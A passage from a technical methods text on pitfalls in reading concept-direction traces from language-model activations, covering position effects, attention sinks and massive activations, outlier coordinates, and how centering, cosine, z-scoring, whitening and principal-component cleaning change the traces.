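*Short Data, Long Context* (2026) fed a model the same tokens 64 times, at positions 2,048 tokens apart. The embeddings were identical each time, but the activations diverged, and the divergence grew from layer to layer.

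Models also compute position-like quantities that they use in their predictions. The clearest case is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the current line, although it receives only tokens. A linear readout of the residual stream after layer 1 recovered this count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect).

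The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, with 95 percent of its variance in six dimensions. The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. Deleting the six-dimensional part hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break, and replacing it with the values for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

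If a concept direction overlaps with those six dimensions, its trace could rise and fall as a line fills up, then start over after the line break, in a regular wave unrelated to the concept. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap for emotion directions, so the study shows that such an artifact is possible but not how large it is.

Activations contain linear information about how far along a text the token is. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to predict from a single activation which tenth of a reasoning text the token came from. The classifiers were right 27 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On texts longer than 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell to between 13 and 25 percent. The researchers caution that the classifiers may pick up token position and typical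 length instead of real progress on the problem. Either signal complicates reading a trace, because v may point partly toward it.

### How position gets into the direction

If the positive examples are longer than the negative ones, their averages include more late tokens. Write q_t for the position part at token t, and g₊(t) and g₋(t) for the share of the average that comes from position t in the positive and negative examples. The difference of means then contains the term

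Σ_t (g₊(t) − g₋(t)) q_t

which has the same form as the vocabulary term. It vanishes if the researcher cuts all examples to the same length and averages over the same positions.

Suppose the angry stories are 300 tokens long and the calm ones 200, and averaging starts at token 50, so the average positions are 175 and 125. Each further token adds 0.02 to the activation along some direction u, and anger adds 1 along a direction perpendicular to u. The 50-token gap also contributes 50 × 0.02 = 1 to v along u, so v points equally toward anger and toward "later in the text". The trace then rises by 0.7 when anger appears in a new reply, but by 5.7 over 400 tokens of a calm reply.

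For some of the traits that people monitor, responses with and without the trait often differ in length. In 1,200 responses from Google's Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that longer responses got higher sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of 0.18 overall and 0.55 where the user claimed authority. Praise adds words, as the paper notes, but the judges may also have rewarded length. The correlation was −0.16 in the category where users sought ego validation, because the most sycophantic replies were short and effusive. A sycophancy direction could therefore also represent a late or an early position in the text, depending on the prompts.

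*Rift* (2026) measures how varied a model's activations are when it lies and when it is honest. The lie prompts were longer, so the paper also tests honest prompts padded with repeated filler to match the lengths. Padding raised the honest score from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lies. The measure still separated all 20 pairs, and the paper concludes that the gap is due to deception and not length. But padding removed about a quarter of the gap. A classifier can therefore separate the two groups perfectly even when prompt length has an effect that would be plainly visible in a trace.

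Averaging from a fixed starting token, such as the 50th in the emotion studies, creates a different mismatch. It keeps the unusual first tokens out of the direction v, but a trace usually starts at token 1. The trace's first 49 points then come from positions that were not used to compute v, including those where position matters most.

The choice of a single token can matter just as much. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) sought a direction for short-term versus long-term choices. It first read the activation at the line break just before the model's reply, a token that is the same in every prompt. The difference of means had length 2.62 there and 30.30 at the last token of the choice, and classifier accuracy rose from about 93 to 99.2 percent. Scaling v to length one hides this difference in length, and stray effects such as position can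 make up a larger share of a short vector. The longer vector isn't necessarily cleaner, because short-term and long-term choices end in different words, and some of the 30.30 may come from token identity.

Texts become more formulaic toward the end, as stories resolve and chat replies offer further help. The classifiers of Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues were most confident near the beginning and end of a text, which fits the idea that openings and closings are easy to recognize. If flattering replies tend to end with a warm closing formula and neutral ones stop abruptly, the direction will partly represent that formula, and a trace may rise at the end of any polite reply.

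### The neutral position curve

To check whether a rise in the trace comes from the format, a researcher can have the same model write many replies that are neutral about the concept but share the system prompt, the kind of task and about the same length. Projecting every token onto v and averaging the projections at each position gives a baseline curve for the format. The researcher then plots the trace under study with this curve and a band that contains, say, 95 percent of the neutral replies at each position. If a rise in the trace follows the curve, the concept isn't needed to explain it.

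The numbers in the "Sure, I can help." example are again invented, and the token averages have already been subtracted from them. Subtracting the token averages from the neutral replies too, before averaging by position, avoids removing a token's usual projection twice.

| Token | Difference from token average | Neutral curve at this position | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
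| , | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| I | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| can | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| help | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| . | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The remainder averages about 0.3, the constant concept part that the example started with, and the early peak is gone. The first position is harder to handle in real data. If "Sure" rarely appears except as the first word of a reply, its token average already includes the effect of coming first, and averaging can't separate the token's effect from the position's.

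Averaging replies of different lengths causes another problem. The average at token 500 covers only replies at least that long, which may differ from shorter ones throughout. It helps to compare replies of similar length and to draw a second curve that counts backward from the end, so that closing phrases line up. The neutral replies also need a quick read, because if they all end warmly and the concept is warmth, subtracting their curve removes some of the warmth being studied.

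*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) projected every token of model-written clinical text onto 17 directions, one per disease group, in 170 runs per model of up to 2,000 tokens each. At each token, it subtracted the average of all 17 projections from the projection for the patient's actual disease group. Averaged over runs, the difference stayed positive at every position in every model, and in Qwen3.5 27B the effect size stayed near 0.5 from the 100th token to the 2,000th. This is good evidence that the signal lasts on average, but it helps less with reading a single trace, because at that effect size many individual runs still fall below zero at any given token.

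Lu and colleagues make a similar comparison over whole conversations. They averaged each turn's projection onto the main axis along which a model's personas differ. These averages often fell over conversations about therapy and philosophy, generally stayed level in coding conversations, and started low and rose in some writing conversations. Position alone can't explain the fall, because it should have moved the projection the same way in every kind of conversation. The vocabulary of therapy still might, since it is very different from that of coding.

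## Attention sinks and extreme coordinates

Nearly all of the extra length of the first token's activation vector comes from a few coordinates. A *massive activation* is a coordinate of one token's activation that is orders of magnitude larger than typical coordinates. A token with a massive activation is usually also an *attention sink*. An *outlier dimension* is a fixed coordinate of the residual stream, such as number 2533, with unusually large values or variance. Massive activations recur in the same few outlier dimensions.

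In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel reported in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few "rogue" dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity between activations, so two texts may look alike because of those dimensions alone. Mingjie Sun and colleagues named massive activations in 2024. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) summarizes their finding that these values are thousands of times the median, mostly occur at the start token or at delimiters, and cause the model to collapse if even the largest few are set to zero. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) restates the 2024 definition, which requires a value to exceed 100 and be more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same activation.

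### How one coordinate becomes enormous

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026; the first author is a different Sun) traces the process step by step in Llama and Qwen models. It begins with attention, which applies the same linear map to the first token in every text because that token can attend only to itself. In the early layers, this map turns the token's activation toward one direction, s.

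An early feed-forward block responds very strongly to that direction. For such a token, the block's output in an affected coordinate k is approximately

λ_k (s · h̃)²

where h̃ is the rescaled activation that enters the block and λ_k is a constant that depends on the block's weights. Only a few coordinates have a very large λ_k. Because of the square, a token whose activation has twice the component along s gets four times the output. The affected coordinates all respond to nearly the same s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed ratios.

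The residual stream then carries the value upward. The middle layers typically add values to these coordinates that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the massive activation. Near the top, one or a few blocks add about the same value with the opposite sign, which returns the coordinates to an ordinary size. In Qwen3 8B, the jump occurs in the seventh of 36 layers and the cancellation in the last two. A trace taken two thirds of the way up, as in most of the emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues, would fall between such a jump and cancellation, where the coordinates are still extreme.

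The rescaling before each attention layer turns a token with a massive activation into an attention sink. If one coordinate is in the thousands and the rest are around 3, rescaling leaves the rest close to zero. Tokens with massive activations therefore enter attention as nearly the same vector, whatever words they are. That vector is easy to distinguish from all others, and some attention heads (the units that attend in parallel) give it much of their attention. Sun and colleagues suggest that this lets a head ignore distant text when it isn't useful.

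Almost any token can become a sink if it comes first. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item at the first position in seven models, between 98.4 and 99.9 percent developed massive activations. Periods and newlines can develop massive activations later in a text, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves and so resemble a first token. Runs of one repeated token can also develop them.

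### Where the 2026 accounts differ

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the first token's isolation but explains its effect through variance. Attention outputs a weighted average over the attended tokens, and averages of many different vectors vary less than single vectors. The first token attends only to itself, so its output keeps its full variance. In Llama 2 7B, this unusual output strongly activates feed-forward unit 7890, which the researchers call a super neuron. Most of that unit's output weights are near zero, so its signal goes almost entirely to a few coordinates, including 2533. The same explanation covers repeated tokens, because averaging identical vectors doesn't reduce their variance.

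Their interventions are the best causal evidence in these studies. When they blocked the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became a sink. It also became a sink when they amplified its attention output's deviation from the average, but not when they multiplied the whole output by the same factor. A sink therefore doesn't need to be the first token, and lengthening the attention output alone isn't enough to create one.

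Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace the emergence of massive activations to one layer per model, such as layer 2 in Mistral 7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 7 in Qwen3 8B. They give more weight to the rescaling step just before the feed-forward block. At that layer, the step amplifies the first token much more than the others. When they removed the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers but then faded. Removing only the rescaling step left a much smaller massive activation that persisted.

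In all three accounts, an early feed-forward block does most of the amplification and the residual stream preserves the result, but the accounts disagree about how much of this is necessary. Sun and colleagues find two amplifying blocks in Qwen2.5 7B. They also trained 7B models from scratch, and a version with attention layers but no feed-forward blocks still reached values of 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard design. The accounts also differ about the top of the network. Shi and colleagues see massive activations at the first token again in the last two layers and don't explain them, so a trace from those layers needs its own check.

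The papers disagree most about whether massive activations cause attention sinks. Li and colleagues and Shi and colleagues think they do. In one model that Sun and colleagues trained, rearranging the rescaling steps cut the largest value from 3,818 to 92 but lowered the share of heads with a sink only from 46.0 to 42.0 percent. A model can therefore have sinks without massive activations. The findings are compatible if massive activations produce the sinks in standard models, while models trained without massive activations form them another way. The extreme coordinates matter more for a trace than the attention does, because a sink with ordinary coordinates does not stretch the curve.

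### Sizes and coordinates in named models

Chen and colleagues ran open models on the same 5,000 texts. The table gives the largest absolute value at one representative layer and the median absolute value in the same token's activation.

| Model | Largest value | Median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,600 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
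| Gemma 2 9B | 1,656 | 1.50 | 1,100 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 157,696 | 122 | 1,300 |
| Gemma 3 27B Instruct | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |

The value for Gemma 2 27B, the model in Hollowell's replication, is a single coordinate more than three times as large as the mean norm of a whole activation at that model's last layer. In the Gemma models, the largest values build up gradually over many layers instead of jumping. These models also rescale each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. A similar design suppressed massive activations in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, but it does not guarantee small values.

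Of the 24 models in the main comparison, 20 met the 2024 definition, but a model that doesn't meet it can still have coordinates large enough to distort a trace. Qwen2.5 1.5B has a coordinate that reaches 7,968, and it misses the definition only because the median at that token is 13.9, which makes the ratio about 570. The median doesn't change how much that coordinate distorts a projection.

The studies name the affected coordinates for a few models: 2533 in Llama 2 7B, and 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama 3 8B. For any other model, a researcher can run ordinary texts through it and list the coordinates with the largest absolute values at the layer of the trace. The list should come from the exact model being studied, because instruction tuning can change these values. It lowered the maximum in Qwen2.5 32B from 30,848 to 22,144, though it barely changed the maximum in the 7B version (13,248 before,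 13,312 after).

### One coordinate on the trace

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an anger trace normally stays between −2 and 2. One token has a coordinate of 1,000, and the anger direction v has a weight of 0.02 on that coordinate. The coordinate alone adds 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 to the projection. This is ten times the largest ordinary value, so the token would be far above the rest of the trace in any text.

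A weight of 0.02 is close to what a random direction would have, so it doesn't indicate that the direction was badly learned. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, a random unit-length direction has a typical weight of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, on each coordinate. Most directions, including ones unrelated to anger, would therefore have a large peak or trough at this token.

The cosine score hides the problem without solving it. Suppose that ordinary activations have length 50, so projections between −2 and 2 correspond to cosines between −0.04 and 0.04. The sink token's other coordinates also have a combined length of 50, which makes its full length about 1,001. If those coordinates contribute between −2 and 2 to the projection, the total is between 18 and 22 and the cosine is between 0.018 and 0.022. The token now looks ordinary on the plot, but its score stays near 0.02 regardless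 of the text. A change in the concept that would move another token's cosine from −0.04 to 0.04 moves this one's by only 0.004.

### One coordinate in the direction

A sink token can also contaminate v. Suppose every example text starts with a token whose outlier coordinate is 1,000, and this coordinate averages zero over all other tokens. Suppose also that the angry stories are 50 tokens long and the calm ones 100. The coordinate then averages 1,000/50 = 20 over the angry stories and 1,000/100 = 10 over the calm ones, so the difference of means is 10 in that coordinate.

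If anger adds a vector of length 1, at right angles to the outlier coordinate, then after scaling to unit length v has a weight of 0.995 on the outlier coordinate and only 0.1 along anger. This direction separates the example texts perfectly because it measures text length. In a trace, the sink token would score about 995. At any other token, anger would add 0.1 to the score, while a fluctuation of 1 in the outlier coordinate would add almost 1.

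Anyone who looked at v would notice a weight of 0.995, but milder contamination is easier to miss. If the angry stories have 1,000 tokens and the calm ones 1,100, the difference in means is 0.09, and the weight on the outlier coordinate is also about 0.09. That weight looks harmless, but it adds 90 to the projection at the sink token.

More generally, if the massive value is M, and the positive and negative texts have n₊ and n₋ sink tokens in L₊ and L₋ tokens, the contamination is

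M (n₊/L₊ − n₋/L₋)

Equal lengths are therefore enough only if the texts also have the same number of sink tokens. If the texts all have 100 tokens but the angry ones contain a second sink, perhaps at a newline, the difference is again 10. Starting the average at the 50th token, as the emotion studies did, excludes the first token but not a sink at a later newline.

### Four remedies and their costs

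The most direct remedy is to leave sink tokens out of the averages when learning v and to leave gaps for them in the trace. The tokens must stay in the model's input, because if a researcher deletes the first token, the next one becomes the first and will almost certainly develop a massive activation.

Excluding tokens by the measured size of their coordinates is better than excluding them by type. Tigges and colleagues found that commas and periods can hold information about sentiment, which a rule that dropped all punctuation would discard. Dropping a token with massive activations loses less, since Shi and colleagues found that the first token's activation in Qwen3 4B stays nearly the same across inputs once the massive activation has formed. Its small coordinates may still differ between texts, so dropping it may lose some information.

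The weight of v on each outlier coordinate is easy to report and should appear next to the coordinate's typical and extreme values, because the product of weight and value is the coordinate's contribution to the trace. A weight of 0.02 contributes less than 0.1 if the coordinate stays below 5, but about 353 if it reaches 17,664.

The third remedy is the coordinate-removal check, which recomputes the trace with the outlier coordinates set to zero. If O is the set of outlier coordinates, the new value at token t is

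p′_t = p_t − Σ_(j in O) h_tj v_j

where h_tj is coordinate j of the activation. The table continues the first example, with one outlier coordinate, a weight of 0.02 and invented values.

| Token | Outlier coordinate | Its contribution | Trace | Trace without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start marker) | 1,000 | 20.0 | **20.6** | 0.6 |
| The | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| letter | −5 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
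| (newline) | 900 | 18.0 | 18.2 | 0.2 |
| furious | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | **1.8** |

The original trace has two huge peaks and an apparently flat remainder. After removal, the highest token is "furious". (That peak may still come from the word itself, which this check does not address.)

The researcher should choose O on neutral text before looking at the trace. Otherwise, they could keep removing coordinates until an unwelcome peak disappears. As a control, they can remove the same number of randomly chosen coordinates, which should change little. For cosine scores, they must also recalculate the activation's length without the removed coordinates. If v has a large weight on those coordinates, they need to rescale the rest of v to length one. For a difference of means, this gives exactly the direction the researcher would have learned with those coordinates set to zero from the start. In the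 second example, it recovers the pure anger direction.

If a peak remains after the extreme coordinates are removed, it did not come from them. Its disappearance is harder to interpret, because an outlier coordinate could also carry some information about the concept. In that case, it helps to check whether the peak also appears at the same kind of token in neutral texts.

The last remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation before learning and reading the direction. This stops coordinates with large variance from dominating, but it handles sink tokens poorly. Across a 50-token and a 100-token story from the second example, the outlier coordinate is 1,000 at two of the 150 tokens and about zero elsewhere. Its standard deviation is about 115, so each sink token is still 8.6 standard deviations above the mean, while a fluctuation of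 1 at an ordinary token shrinks to less than 0.01. Computing the standard deviation without the sink tokens avoids shrinking the ordinary fluctuations but puts the sink tokens even further from the mean, so they have to be removed from the trace either way.

Standardizing also gives low-variance coordinates as much influence as high-variance ones, though some of the low-variance coordinates may be mostly noise. It changes the direction too, so a v learned on raw activations is not valid for standardized ones. Whitening goes further by also removing correlations between coordinates.

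### Coordinates that do real work

Zeroing a coordinate in the trace does not affect the model, but zeroing it while the model runs can severely impair it. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the first token's four largest coordinates at the input of each full-attention layer in six models. Mean accuracy over ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent. In two of the models, they also tried zeroing four random coordinates, and performance stayed near normal.

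Vemula tested whether models develop massive activations only because one residual stream has to serve as both scratchpad and answer. The test model had a second, protected stream for its answer, and the outlier formed again in that stream. It was smaller relative to the median dimension than in a standard model (7.0 against 28.3), but more concentrated on the start token. Vemula concludes that the feature probably has a function. Several models trained by Sun and colleagues had much smaller massive activations and predicted text about as well, which is evidence that other mechanisms can replace the feature.

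A model can need a coordinate that carries no information about anger, such as one that supplies the same constant in every text. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, replaced the massive coordinates at one layer of a small model, Phi-2, with their averages over a corpus. The model's next-token loss rose by only 0.086, so at that layer the model mostly needs these coordinates as constants. This supports leaving them out of a trace, although the test used only 16 sentences.

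Outlier dimensions may behave differently in the last layer. According to Tuomi's summary, Macocco and colleagues reported in 2025 that outlier dimensions in this layer raise the scores of frequent words as next-token predictions. A last-layer trace that puts weight on these dimensions could therefore rise wherever the model expects a common word. Removing the dimensions would then remove a real part of the model's prediction, though not one that concerns the concept.

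Removing outlier coordinates leaves behind a shared direction spread over many coordinates. In Phi-2, Tuomi averaged activations over ordinary text, skipping the first 16 positions to avoid sinks. This average had a norm of 33 to 44 percent of the mean activation norm through most of the network. Removing this direction from the activations at one layer raised the loss by 0.493, almost six times as much as fixing the massive coordinates did there.

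If v overlaps with the shared direction, the whole trace moves up or down by an amount that can depend on the kind of text. After the model's own rescaling, the average for prose had a cosine of only 0.76 to 0.84 with the average for code. A trace could therefore shift where the text changes from an explanation to a block of code, even after the researcher has removed every extreme coordinate.

### Other patterns in hybrid models

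Many newer models combine full attention, which gives each token access to all earlier tokens, with linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state. Su and colleagues found that massive activations in these hybrid models spike just before each full-attention layer. In ten small models with one full-attention layer in every twelve, the sink token's largest coordinate peaked just before the full-attention layers, relative to the preceding linear-attention layers, in 99.4 to 100 percent of cases.

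The values between spikes fall further when the full-attention layers are farther apart. When one layer in twelve used full attention, these values averaged 5 to 47 percent of the smaller neighboring spike. When one layer in three did, they averaged 78 to nearly 100 percent, close to the long plateau of a standard transformer. The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5, which has three linear-attention layers before each full-attention layer.

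The choice of layer therefore matters more in hybrids. A coordinate may be massive just before a full-attention layer and much smaller two layers later, so a list of outliers from one layer may not apply to the next. The token with the largest coordinate also changes more often between layers. To avoid losing track of it, Su and colleagues first identified the token that receives the most attention and followed it through all the layers.

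Qwen3.5's massive activations are also comparatively small, possibly because its full-attention layers have output gates, which let the model scale down what attention adds. In models that Su and colleagues trained, adding such gates greatly reduced the spikes, although small ones remained in the same places. A value of 956 still adds 19 to a projection through a weight of 0.02, so these models need the same checks.

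## Centering, normalization and removing shared components

Before plotting a trace, researchers often subtract an average, divide by a length or remove shared components from the concept direction, and these steps can make the curves look very different. If a step subtracts the same number from the projection at every token, or divides every projection by the same number, the curve keeps its shape and only the values on the axis change.

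### Subtracting one mean

Global centering subtracts one vector μ, the mean activation over a large reference corpus, from every activation:

(h_t − μ) · v = h_t · v − μ · v = p_t − μ · v

The term μ · v does not depend on t, so it is the same number at every token. For any two tokens s and t it drops out of the difference:

(p_t − μ · v) − (p_s − μ · v) = p_t − p_s

Global centering therefore moves the whole raw trace up or down without changing its shape, so the peaks, slopes and rankings stay the same.

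Centering subtracts the same number from every projection, so the differences between tokens stay the same even though the plot looks very different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mean projection is 40 and two tokens have projections of 41 and 39. After centering they are at +1 and −1. The gap is still 2, but two values that seemed nearly equal now seem to show one angry token and one calm one. The sign only indicates whether a token is above or below the corpus average. With a reference corpus whose mean is 38, both tokens would be positive.

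Global centering subtracts the same value from every token, so it cannot remove a peak on a comma. In the "Sure, I can help." example, subtracting the overall mean of 2.0 lowers the projection on the comma from 4.6 to 2.6 and the projection on the period from 3.0 to 1.0, so the comma is still 1.6 higher.

Centering is useful because zero then corresponds to the mean, μ, but it can also hide a constant level. If a model flatters in all its replies and μ is computed from those replies, the centered trace will be near zero throughout.

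*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that a constant offset does not affect a difference of means either, because it cancels when m₋ is subtracted from m₊. The offset may matter for other recipes, such as the one in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026). That recipe first subtracts the mean of neutral prompts and weights examples unequally, so the offset could change how much each example counts.

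### Dividing by length

The cosine score divides each projection by the length of that token's activation:

c_t = (h_t · v) / ‖h_t‖

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) uses cosine to compare features found by different methods because it cancels activation norms. An appendix shows that the ratio between average projections on concept-related and neutral sentences, by contrast, depends on the norms in both sets.

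Whether cosine is the better choice depends on why the activation got longer. If the whole vector was stretched uniformly, the cosine correctly stays the same. But if the model adds information about an unrelated topic, at right angles to v, the cosine falls even though the concept part has not changed. For example, if the projection stays at 5 while the norm grows from 100 to 125, the cosine drops by a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.04.

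Cosine also keeps any effect that token identity and position have on the angle. It discards whatever the norm contributes, such as the effect on prediction quality that Aparin and Gaintseva found.

Centering can change the shape of a cosine trace. The centered cosine is

((h_t − μ) · v) / ‖h_t − μ‖

and its denominator changes by a different amount at each token. To continue the example, suppose that μ has length 40 and points exactly along v. Token A has a projection of 41 and another 30 units at right angles to v. Token B has a projection of 39 and 10 units at right angles.

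| Score | Token A | Token B | Higher token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 41 | 39 | A |
| Centered projection | +1 | −1 | A |
| Cosine | 0.81 | 0.97 | B |
| Centered cosine | 0.03 | −0.10 | A |

Centering reverses the order of the two cosines. Without it, B scores higher because it has less of anything besides the shared mean.

Researchers center cosines because activations often share a large common component, which makes even unrelated ones look similar. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, reports a cosine of 0.713 between two unrelated recordings in a model that recognizes emotion in speech. Uncentered scores therefore fell in roughly the top quarter of the range.

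If a researcher scales activations to length one, subtracts the mean of the scaled vectors and then projects, they get the ordinary cosine trace minus a constant. The trace changes shape only if the researcher divides by length after centering. The cross-modal study scaled before centering because text activations were about 19 times as long as image activations in one model and 3 times as long in another. Without scaling, the text activations would have dominated the comparison.

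Sink tokens can dominate μ in the same way. If one token in 100 has a coordinate of 17,664, as in Qwen3 8B, it adds about 177 to the mean in that coordinate. After centering, every ordinary token has a value near −177 there, which largely determines its centered cosine. Leaving sink tokens out of μ prevents this. Centered cosines are also unstable for tokens very close to the mean, where a tiny change in the activation can reverse the direction of h_t − μ.

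### Subtracting a different mean at each token

To remove a comma's usual height, a researcher has to subtract a number that depends on the token. Centering by token type uses the average activation μ_w of each token w in neutral text, and centering by position uses the average activation μ_(t) at each position:

(h_t − μ_w) · v = p_t − (average projection of token w)

(h_t − μ_(t)) · v = p_t − (average projection at position t)

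Centering by token type or by position, as with the earlier tables of token averages and neutral position curves, changes the shape of the trace. Centering by token type leaves position effects in place, and centering by position leaves token effects. Both leave effects of topic and grammar, as well as interactions, such as commas having different projections in angry texts.

To correct for both at once, a researcher can fit one regression to neutral text,

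p_t = m + a_w + b_t + error

with one number a_w per token type and one number b_t per position, and then subtract the prediction from the trace. Fitting them together avoids removing the same effect twice when some words mostly occur at certain positions.

An alternative to pooling rare tokens is to mix each token's average with the overall average, giving the token's average a weight of n/(n + k) after n occurrences. If projections of the same token have a standard deviation of 4, and the true averages of different tokens have a standard deviation of 2, the best k is 4²/2² = 4. The token's average then gets a weight of 0.2 after one occurrence and 0.94 after 64.

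### Rescaling the coordinates

After per-coordinate standardization, with σ_j as the standard deviation of coordinate j in reference text and v′ as the direction learned on the standardized activations, the trace is

Σ_j v′_j (h_tj − μ_j) / σ_j = Σ_j (v′_j / σ_j) h_tj − constant

The right-hand side is a raw projection onto a different direction, with coordinates v′_j / σ_j. Standardization therefore changes the trace by changing the direction, and its centering step again only shifts the curve up or down.

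For whitening, let C be the covariance matrix of the reference activations and d the raw difference of means. Learning and reading the direction in whitened coordinates then gives

(h_t − μ) · C⁻¹d

This is also a raw projection minus a constant. When C describes the variation within each class, C⁻¹d is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical way to separate two groups.

Both methods reduce the weight of coordinates that vary a lot. Suppose anger adds 1 to each of two uncorrelated coordinates, whose standard deviations from token to token are 10 and 1. On the raw direction, which weights them equally, anger raises the projection by 0.2 standard deviations of the noise. Whitening weights them by 0.01 and 1, and anger then raises the projection by 1.0 standard deviations, five times as much.

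The same weighting can also obscure a signal. Suppose instead that anger adds 1 only to the noisy coordinate, and that sampling error adds 0.05 to the quiet one. Whitening gives them weights of 1/100 = 0.01 and 0.05/1 = 0.05, so the direction points mostly along the quiet coordinate, which contains only error.

This problem grows with the number of coordinates. Gemma 2 27B has 4,608 coordinates, so C has about 10.6 million distinct entries to estimate. Kuli had a milder version of this problem, with 240 recordings of 4,096 coordinates each, and reduced the standardized coordinates to 30 combinations before training classifiers.

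### Z-scoring the finished trace

Some plots show each trace after subtracting its own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation:

z_t = (p_t − mean of p) / (standard deviation of p)

This keeps the shape but hides how large the movements are. Here are two invented traces over four tokens.

| Token | Flat trace | Moving trace | Flat, z-scored | Moving, z-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
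| 2 | 2.1 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | −3 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

The second trace moves 50 times as far as the first, but their z-scores are identical. Z-scoring gives every trace a standard deviation of 1, so a text in which nothing happens looks as eventful as one with a real change. It also gives every trace a mean of zero, so a reply that is angry throughout can look the same as one that is calm throughout.

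Correlation also hides differences in level and scale between traces, because it z-scores both. *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared emotion traces from real legal depositions with traces from simulated ones. The average correlation was only 0.148, but it exceeded all 1,000 values obtained by shuffling the order of the simulated traces. In one plotted pair, the real scores ranged from about 0.05 to 0.30 and the simulated ones from 0.00 to 0.08, a range about a third as wide. The correlation could not reveal this difference, which the researchers found by looking at the unstandardized curves.

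A sink token makes z-scoring worse. In the earlier example, the two sinks (a start marker at 20.6 and a newline at 18.2) raise the trace's mean so much that "furious" falls below it, with a z-score of −0.7.

To express traces in standard-deviation units, a researcher can compute the mean and standard deviation on neutral text and use the same two numbers for every trace, so that a flat trace stays flat.

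### Removing what neutral text has in common

Sofroniew and colleagues used another correction, which cleans the direction instead of the finished trace. They had found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the readings. So they collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed their principal components, which are the directions along which these activations vary most, in decreasing order. They kept the top components that together explained 50 percent of the variance and projected them out of each emotion vector:

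ṽ = v − Σ_k (v · u_k) u_k

where u_1, u_2 and so on are the components, each of length one. Because ṽ is at right angles to every u_k, nothing in an activation along those components can affect h_t · ṽ. For a raw projection, cleaning the direction therefore has the same effect as cleaning every activation. For a cosine it does not, since ‖h_t‖ still includes the removed components.

Sofroniew and colleagues report that this step reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but they don't say by how much. They also report that their qualitative findings hold with the uncleaned vectors, which is reassuring about their conclusions.

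A small change in the direction can greatly change a trace. If v has a weight of 0.1 on a component along which tokens vary with a standard deviation of 40, that component alone gives the trace a standard deviation of 4. Removing the component from v reduces v's squared length by only 1 percent.

Hollowell reconstructed the neutral set for the Gemma 2 27B replication because the original transcripts are not public. The new set has 500 dialogues, written by the same model with the original prompt and screened for emotional content. Cleaning against them removed 18 percent of the variance of the raw emotion vectors. The 50 percent in the rule refers to the variance of neutral text, so the two figures need not match. More than half of the cleaned vectors still peaked on structural tokens, so this step cannot replace token averages.

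It is also unclear what the step removes. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, a follow-up on six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell (2026) suggested that it most likely removes information about word frequency, length and formatting, but did not measure them.

Several later studies computed the components from one averaged activation per text. Those components describe how neutral texts differ from one another. Most texts contain commas, so averaging hides much of the difference between a comma and a noun, and the leading components may not capture it. Computing the components from single-token activations, excluding the sinks, seems better for reducing token-level artifacts.

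### What later users found

Khan and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they kept both the raw and cleaned directions in two small Qwen2.5 models. They warn that cleaning may remove information relevant to sentiment along with the noise. AUROC in the table is the probability that a text with the emotion scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, cleaned | 3B, raw | 3B, cleaned |
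|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting single emotions (AUROC) | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine with a sentiment direction from tweets | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Classifying tweets from eight emotion scores | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Classifying movie reviews from eight emotion scores | 81.9% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 78.2% |

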